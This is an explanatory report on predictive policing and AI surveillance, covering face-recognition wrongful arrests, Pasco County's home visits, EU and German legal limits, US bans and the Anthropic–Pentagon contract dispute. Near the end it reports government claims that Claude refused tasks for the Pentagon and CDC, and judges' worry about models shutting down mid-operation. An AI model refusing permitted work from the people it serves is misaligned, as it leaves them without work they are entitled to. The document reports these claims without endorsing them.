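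In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who had identified him as a suspect, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio had gone to jail over a fraudulent cheque, although he was not at the bank when somebody tried to cash it. Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that Osorio would not have faced a warrant if the detective had fully explained how he made the identification. The case has not yet gone to trial, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

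The seventeen known mistakes are weak evidence about the error rate, even though they are few beside the many thousands of searches that police run. The AI Incident Database, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Miami police ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned about the searches. Innocent people who do not know about a false match cannot report it, and some may plead guilty to get out of jail.

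### Mobile Fortify and proof of citizenship

Since the spring of 2025, immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. A fact sheet by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, says the Department of Homeland Security put the app into use while still testing it. According to documents collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, people have no right to refuse the scan, and the government keeps their photos for 15 years even if the app finds no match.

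Laperruque quotes an allegation by Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, that ICE officials had called an apparent match by the app a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Thompson said they had also told the committee that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies someone as an alien.

The department's written policies contradict Thompson's claim. In an April 2025 letter to Congress, sent before Thompson made his claim, DHS (2025) said that ICE must immediately and carefully investigate signs that a person may be a US citizen. EPIC (2025) cites a DHS policy, the most recent it knew of, that prohibits using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the app's purpose as confirming identities when officers have limited information. Thompson's account could still be accurate, because supervisors may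 give officers instructions that differ from written policy.

The app's results are a good reason not to treat a match as definitive. Two scans of the woman officers arrested in Woodburn returned two different people, so at least one must have been wrong. A letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) describes a different failure, in which agents held Mubashir, a 20-year-old US citizen in Minnesota, until they had scanned him at an ICE building. He said they refused to look at the passport on his phone. Even when a scan helps to clear someone, it is a poor substitute for looking at the documents they offer.

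Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

### Repeated home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, north of Tampa, began a program in 2011 that is probably the clearest American example of pre-crime. The office acted on predictions, whereas police usually use face recognition to investigate crimes that have already happened.

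Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi (2020) reported in *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation, that the office scored people on their criminal histories, including arrests that had not led to a conviction. Appearing in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim, could also raise a person's score. Analysts then picked about 100 "prolific offenders" from the highest scorers, and deputies visited them without a warrant or evidence of a new crime.

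Nearly 1,000 people became targets in five years, and at least one in ten was under 18. Deputies visited one 15-year-old's home 21 times in about five months. They also cited families for minor violations such as uncut grass, and one target's mother received a $2,500 fine for keeping chickens. A former deputy summed up the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

The sheriff, Chris Nocco, credited the program with a fall in burglaries and other property crime. But the reporters found that property crime had fallen about as much in neighbouring areas, while violent crime had risen in Pasco. This comparison gives no sign that the visits worked, though it cannot isolate their effect.

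Four residents sued in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice. Police may ordinarily walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may. The residents argued that the deputies had gone far beyond this by returning repeatedly, refusing to leave and threatening fines. They also said the office had punished parents for their children's supposed future crimes and had never given anyone a chance to contest being on the list.

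In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted violating the plaintiffs' rights under the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments and agreed to pay $105,000. It had already ended the program. The admission is unusually broad, but it is not a court ruling, so it does not bind other police forces.

### No notice, secret methods and lasting records

The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means telling people what they are accused of and giving them a fair chance to respond. Flagged people often get neither notice nor a chance to respond. For example, a driver who does not know that software flagged a trip to the border cannot explain that the trip was for a funeral.

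Even people who learn they were flagged have difficulty challenging the flag when the method is secret. Defendants identified through a face search need to know what image the police used, who else the software returned and where each person ranked. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga was entitled to such details about the search in his case. He spent four years in detention, according to the AI Incident Database.

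A record can be hard to correct even after a person wins their case. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a Jacksonville man it calls "Nick". A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but a police report that should have been erased remained. If another database has copied such a report, the arrest can count against an innocent person in a later score.

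Critics also object that people can suffer something like punishment without any finding that they did wrong. A criminal court could not fine a mother or send officers to her door every week because it expected her son to steal. Deputies in Pasco County could do much the same by treating each visit as a routine check and each fine as the penalty for a separate violation.

US law gives these objections limited support. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), Louisville police had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to due process. Being on a police list may therefore not entitle someone to a hearing unless officials also take away something more concrete, such as a job or a legal right.

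A practical reply is also that police cannot investigate a suspect they have to warn first. This can justify waiting to tell someone about a flag until an investigation is over. It is a poor reason for keeping a list secret for years, and no reason for secrecy once deputies visit someone at home, because the person then knows that the police are interested.

### Hiding the source from the court

Some officers hide the role of software from judges as well as suspects through parallel construction, which means concealing what really prompted a stop or search by giving another, lawful-looking reason for it. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips from wiretaps, informants and other sources to agents around the country, who had instructions to leave the unit out of their reports and testimony. The Border Patrol's "whisper stops" work in much the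 same way.

Concealment deprives the defence of evidence as well as an explanation. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide on face recognition that advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." A jury might want to know if a search had ranked someone else above the defendant. According to a news summary in the AI Incident Database, a detective in Reno, Nevada, testified that she had orders not to write a report after she concluded that an officer had jailed the wrong man.

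Relying on an undisclosed face search can also damage a good case. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) concerns a Cleveland murder investigation in which a face search returned "multiple photos of multiple people". Detectives focused on one of them, Tolbert, and applied for a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the face search. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged him with murder. According to ACLU of Ohio, the trial judge excluded the evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. The prosecution might have avoided this problem if the detectives had found independent evidence against Tolbert before applying for the warrant and had told the judge about the face search.

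Agencies reply that criminals would learn to avoid methods described in open court. A judge can address this concern by examining sensitive details in private. Parallel construction prevents that private review because the judge does not know there is anything to examine.

### Whether a score can justify a stop

If police disclosed that a score had prompted a stop, a court would have to decide whether the score amounted to reasonable suspicion. In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), law professor Andrew Ferguson argued that the reasonable suspicion rule developed when officers usually knew nothing about the strangers they were watching and had to judge them by what they did. Now an officer can identify a stranger and call up a detailed history. Ferguson warned that data about a person might at some point satisfy the legal test even if the person had done nothing suspicious.

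A score can also change how an officer interprets ordinary behaviour. Suppose an average man on a street has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying an illegal gun, and a man with a high score has a 1 in 20 chance. Both adjust their waistbands in a way that is 20 times as common among people carrying guns as among people who aren't. The average man's chance rises to about 2% and the other man's to about 51%. An officer could plausibly stop only the second man, although both did the same thing. If his score rests on arrests that didn't lead to convictions, past police attention has reduced his freedom to walk down the street without being stopped.

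Supporters of data-driven stops can cite *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), in which the Supreme Court allowed a deputy to stop a truck because a database showed that its owner's licence had been revoked. The deputy had seen no bad driving, and the Court repeated that reasonable suspicion requires considerably less than a 51% chance of being right. But the database entry suggested an offence already under way, since the owner was breaking the law if he was driving.

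Reasonable suspicion concerns a crime that is happening or about to happen, and crime scores rarely predict anything so immediate. The developers of Chicago's list claimed that 29% of their top 400 would be involved in gun violence within 18 months, some of them as victims. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, it is about 1 in 1,900 per person on any given day, so a score like this falls far short of reasonable suspicion by itself.

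Scholars disagree about whether a much more accurate score would be enough to justify a stop or search. Jane Bambauer's "Hassle" (2015) argues that courts should consider how many innocent people a selection method subjects to stops and searches, as well as whether the suspicion is individual. An algorithm that rarely bothered innocent people could pass her test. Kiel Brennan-Marquez's "Plausible Cause" (2017) responds to this kind of argument that, however accurate the method, a judge must be able to examine an explanation of why the facts suggest wrongdoing. Bambauer's approach would at least require police to publish error rates, which they seldom do now. Brennan-Marquez's gives more protection to an individual driver, who would have a stated reason to dispute instead of an unexplained number.

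### When a company does the searching

Police need no suspicion for a search that a private company carries out on its own initiative, because the Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches by private parties. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), courier employees opened a damaged package and found white powder, and the Court held that federal agents could, without a warrant, look again at what the employees had already seen. Police who want to look further may need a warrant.

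The rule now applies to companies that can search millions of faces or conversations. In September 2023 a face recognition system at a Reno casino flagged Jason Killinger to security guards as a possible match for someone else, and police took him into custody. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes his claim that officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests because they lack training in using such matches.

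Courts decide whether a company acted as the government's agent by looking at who proposed the search and whether the company had its own reason for it. A casino that wants to keep out people it has banned clearly has one, as does an AI company that wants to avoid helping a killer. If police asked either to look for a particular person, the defence would have a better argument that the company was the government's agent.

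A law requiring AI companies to scan every conversation would strengthen that argument further. US law on child abuse imagery avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A duty to report threats could work the same way, although each company would still decide how much to monitor.

### How to test the claim that a flag is only a lead

Police and vendors say a match or a score only suggests where to look. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet says a face search result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told reporters he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face match as probable cause, according to Biometric Update. His officers nevertheless arrested Richardson and "Nick".

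The defence is sound in principle, because detectives have always followed up weak tips, most of which come to nothing. Some evidence also suggests that officers reject leads. West Fargo's police did not charge Lipps, and even if each of Miami's 186 arrests came from a different search, more than nine in ten searches led to no arrest. But Wessler argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024) that warnings do not solve the problem, because the extra steps police take, such as a line-up, can make an unreliable match look more convincing.

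A department could show whether its officers treat flags as leads by keeping a record of:

- every flag or search, including those that led nowhere
- the full list of candidates, and which one the officer chose
- what the officer checked before acting, and when
- the flags that officers rejected, and why
- what the officer told the judge
- whether the person turned out to be the right one

Fargo has begun collecting some of this information. A temporary order requires police commanders to approve each face search in advance and track every submission, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

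The share of flags that officers reject would be especially useful for showing whether they check flags before acting on them. If a tool is right 10% of the time and officers act on 90 of every 100 flags, they are treating it as proof, regardless of department policy. If they reject 85 after checking and most of the remaining 15 are right, the checks are working. Departments could also test detectives with practice cases that contain a convincing but wrong match, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners are paying attention.

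## What laws, courts and contracts forbid

Police departments record how they handle flags only if they choose to or a law requires it. Few laws deal with crime prediction directly. The European Union bans one form of it, Germany's constitutional court allows the most intrusive data analysis only when there are signs of a real danger, and some American cities and states restrict particular tools. In 2026, one of the most disputed limits on US government surveillance was a clause in an AI company's contract with the Pentagon.

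### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act forbids using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal matters such as someone's behaviour, finances or movements. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities, so a police force may face less risk of a fine than its supplier.

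The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines give an example of a probable breach: a police system that predicts criminal behaviour solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

Few police forces would use a system that relied solely on profiling, so the ban's reach depends largely on the word "solely". The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A detective with a witness and a fingerprint could therefore use software to help judge whether a suspect took part in a robbery, but an officer who merely signs off on a score could not rely on this exception. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains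 that anything police add to a profile to escape the ban must be "real, substantial, and meaningful".

Arrest records are a hard case because an arrest is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an earlier crime. If old arrests qualified for the exception, nearly every police score would be exempt from the ban. The better reading is that the facts must concern the crime that police are trying to solve or prevent.

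The table applies the ban to systems from the United States, Britain and China, as if police in an EU country were running them.

| System | Would the ban stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| China's proposed warning model for Uyghur travellers | Probably, unless officials used it only for national security | It starts from ethnicity and travel bookings |
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Probably | A trained model scored people without any particular crime to investigate |
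| Los Angeles's LASER points | Probably not | People set the points by hand, and the Act does not treat simple rules of this kind as AI |
| Border Patrol's travel flags | Uncertain | They profile movements, but an agency could argue that they pick out suspicious behaviour |
| Britain's serious-violence model | Probably not, if it only informed a probation officer's own assessment | Everyone it scores has a conviction |
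| PredPol's maps | No | They predict places |
| ELITE | No | It finds addresses and does not predict crime |

LASER's escape is odd, because a hand-made points system can do as much harm as a trained model and is often less accurate.

A system that falls under the exception still counts as high-risk, so it is subject to requirements such as human oversight. Those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines don't define where law enforcement ends and national security begins.

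The ban may also cover a private company if the law gives it police powers, if the police ask it to make predictions, or if it has to screen people to meet a legal duty, as banks do for money laundering. OpenAI and Anthropic scan conversations on their own initiative, so their monitoring probably falls outside the ban. A law requiring AI companies to look for dangerous users could bring their software under the ban, at least if the software judged people by their profiles rather than by what they had written.

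Privacy law has had more visible effects on these tools. In September 2024 the Dutch data regulator fined Clearview AI, whose face search led police to Angela Lipps, more than €30 million. The regulator rejected Clearview's argument that helping overworked police forces justified its database. The Dutch justice ministry also told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, a reoffending score the service used about 44,000 times a year. Investigators had found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases.

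### Germany's sliding scale

The German ruling of February 2023 concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police combine separate databases and analyse them to prevent serious crimes. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year on the hessenDATA platform, while Hamburg's had not yet used the power. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) names Palantir as the software's supplier.

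According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the judges accepted that police need such tools to cope with growing amounts of data. But they held that the analysis intrudes on everyone whose data it uses and can produce new information that comes close to a full profile of a person. They also held that police need stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis.

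| Type of analysis | What police must be protecting | How much danger there must be |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any data, with open-ended methods such as data mining or predictions about people | Life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty | An identifiable danger |
| Less intrusive analysis | People or property threatened by fairly serious crime | An identifiable danger, or less if lives are at stake |
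| Narrow searches that reveal no more than officers could find by hand, or that only locate dangerous places | Whatever justified collecting the data | No separate requirement |

A danger is identifiable when specific facts point to a particular kind of harm in the foreseeable future and to the people likely to be involved. A general expectation that somebody will commit a robbery is not enough.

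Both laws failed because they put almost no limits on the data or the methods. They allowed police to search for mere statistical anomalies and to predict which people were dangerous. The judges assessed what the laws permitted, so the states could not defend them by pointing out that current software was less powerful. This approach avoids much of the argument over whether Palantir's software counts as predictive policing.

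The same standard would rule out the Border Patrol's search for unusual journeys, which covers millions of drivers without a specific threat, and Chicago's scoring of everyone with a recent arrest. ELITE would face a different problem, because it uses Medicaid addresses that health officials collected to run a health programme, not to help make arrests. A detective could still use the software to trace the contacts of a man suspected of planning a bombing.

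The ruling did not ban Palantir or automated analysis. The judges let Hesse keep using its system for a few months under strict conditions, including a written justification for each use, and the state then passed a new law. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister said his state would write a legal basis for its own system, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria passed that law in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg passed a similar one in November 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil-rights group behind the Hesse complaint, challenged Bavaria's law in July 2025. German police can still buy the software, but each state must publicly set out what officers may do with it.

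### Britain's plans and Liberty's demands

Britain has no equivalent of either rule, and its government wants police to use more AI. In August 2025 it announced a map, due by 2030, that would predict where knife crime and other offences are likely to happen. The EU's ban would not cover this map, because it predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them. In January 2026 the government promised £115 million over three years for police AI, including a new national centre.

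In Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil-liberties group asks the government for eight safeguards:

- full openness about how police use AI
- binding rules on what data they can put into it
- independent testing before and during use, with a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory
- a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision
- training for every officer who uses AI
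- a traceable record of how each decision was reached
- a right for people affected to be told and to challenge the decision
- an independent regulator to enforce all of this

Several of Liberty's eight demands would have changed cases described earlier. With a right to be told, young men on London's Gangs Matrix could have learned that police had labelled them. Testing Chicago's scores before commanders acted on them would have shown how often the scores were wrong. But the demands do not rule out person-based prediction itself. A model like the ministry's for serious violence could meet all eight and still wrongly flag four men for every one it flagged correctly.

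Britain's data-protection law already limits police lists of this kind, but the regulator did not find the police's use of the Gangs Matrix unlawful until 2018, six years after the list began.

### City bans and state plate-reader laws

No US federal law forbids predictive policing. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, became the first American city to ban it. The ban makes an exception if the city council finds from peer-reviewed research that a tool will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans banned predictive policing that December, and Oakland did so soon after. Santa Cruz's police had stopped using PredPol years before the ban, and New Orleans had ended its Palantir project in 2018. A ban in 2012 might not have stopped the New Orleans project, since Palantir denies that it was predictive policing.

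City bans also don't cover many of the agencies that use these tools. They would not have stopped Pasco County's sheriff or the Border Patrol. They don't necessarily cover private groups either. New Orleans restricted police use of face recognition, but a nonprofit with its own cameras ran live face searches and sent alerts to officers' phones until the police chief paused the alerts in 2025.

State plate-reader laws are more precise. Since July 2025, Virginia has required police to delete most plate records after 21 days and has largely barred them from sharing the records outside the state. Officers may search the records only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or investigating a reasonably suspected crime. Virginia's rules would have prohibited the Oklahoma deputy's search, which had no such purpose. They would also have kept Virginia's records out of the Texas search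 for a woman who had an abortion.

New Hampshire goes much further and requires police to purge a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle. Police there can still catch a stolen car, but they have no archive that software could use to reconstruct a driver's routine. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have set a 60-day limit on keeping most records. State laws do not govern cameras owned by federal agencies, so even New Hampshire's rule would not have stopped the Border Patrol from using the cameras it hides in traffic barrels.

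### The contract terms Anthropic refused to drop

AI companies set their own limits in their terms of use. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid using only a person's traits or profiling to predict that they will commit a crime, in wording close to the EU's ban. The company enforces these terms mainly by closing accounts. Governments are harder to bind because they are large customers and can insist on different terms.

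Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses to keep out products that could expose it to spying or sabotage. Officials then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

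Other AI developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That standard lets the Pentagon use a model for any surveillance the law allows. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which gives its competitors a strong reason not to ask for terms like Anthropic's.

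Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law, and Anthropic sued over both. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

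### What the government argued, and why one judge disagreed

The government mainly argued that the military cannot rely on a supplier that controls what its product will do. Officials cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad. According to Courthouse News, they also said Claude had refused tasks for the Pentagon and for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

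Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers anyone who could manipulate a product so that it fails. According to Bot Mutiny, he did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant. Anthropic denied having a kill switch, but Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about AI models shutting down unexpectedly during important military operations.

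That concern is serious for weapons and battlefield planning, but it applies less to domestic surveillance, where a refusal would usually delay an analysis rather than endanger soldiers. The majority did not have to separate the two uses, because it allowed Hegseth to cut ties entirely without examining each one.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering sabotage and deception, not a company that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk being labelled a threat itself. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,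 Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, noting that it has reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018.

### Why "lawful" allows so much

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, told the appeals court that a promise to stay within the law does little to protect Americans. Their brief, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from phones in the United States, which its analysts needed only internal approval to search. The military also bought location data from apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app. Agencies regard these purchases as lawful, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" would let them run an AI model on all of this data. The brief predates *Chatrie*, but that ruling did not decide whether agencies may buy such data.

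The groups also argue that officials often interpret the law in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let the government demand business records "relevant" to intelligence investigations. Officials secretly decided that this covered records of virtually every American phone call, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Courts rarely get to correct such interpretations because secret surveillance is hard to challenge.

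Anthropic's limit may be narrower than it sounds. The brief cites a report that the company did not object to Claude being used on information collected under foreign intelligence law. One program under that law has nearly 300,000 foreign targets, but it also collects the messages of Americans in contact with them.

### A statute in place of company terms

Anthropic's clause would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse Americans' movements, card payments and search queries in bulk, as it reportedly wanted to, but not from using another company's model to do so. Anthropic's bans on foreign users had the same weakness, since Mali's surveillance platform kept running on other models after Anthropic closed the consultant's account. There is also no public evidence that the Border Patrol's travel flags or the Flock network depend on Claude.

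Company terms also raise a question of legitimacy. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of military AI. Many people who dislike mass surveillance might agree that a private company should not set national policy. Their objection would be to Anthropic making the decision, and Congress could still set a limit itself.

Some conservatives want Congress to reconsider what personal data companies may sell. John Peluso, a policy analyst, argues for this in the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, warning that the government could use purchased data and AI to build the gun registry that gun-rights groups have long opposed. A statute would be public and would bind every agency, whichever AI model it used. The bill to ban government purchases of sensitive data would do part of this, but it has not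 become law.

The phone-records program shows that a statute can also fail if its wording is vague. Congress could reduce this risk by forbidding a specific practice, much as the German judges did when they required an identifiable danger. For example, it could bar agencies from running pattern-finding software on people's travel or spending unless specific facts already connected them to a crime. That rule would have stopped the Border Patrol from flagging Americans for unusual journeys, but detectives could still have looked up the car of someone they had good reason to suspect.
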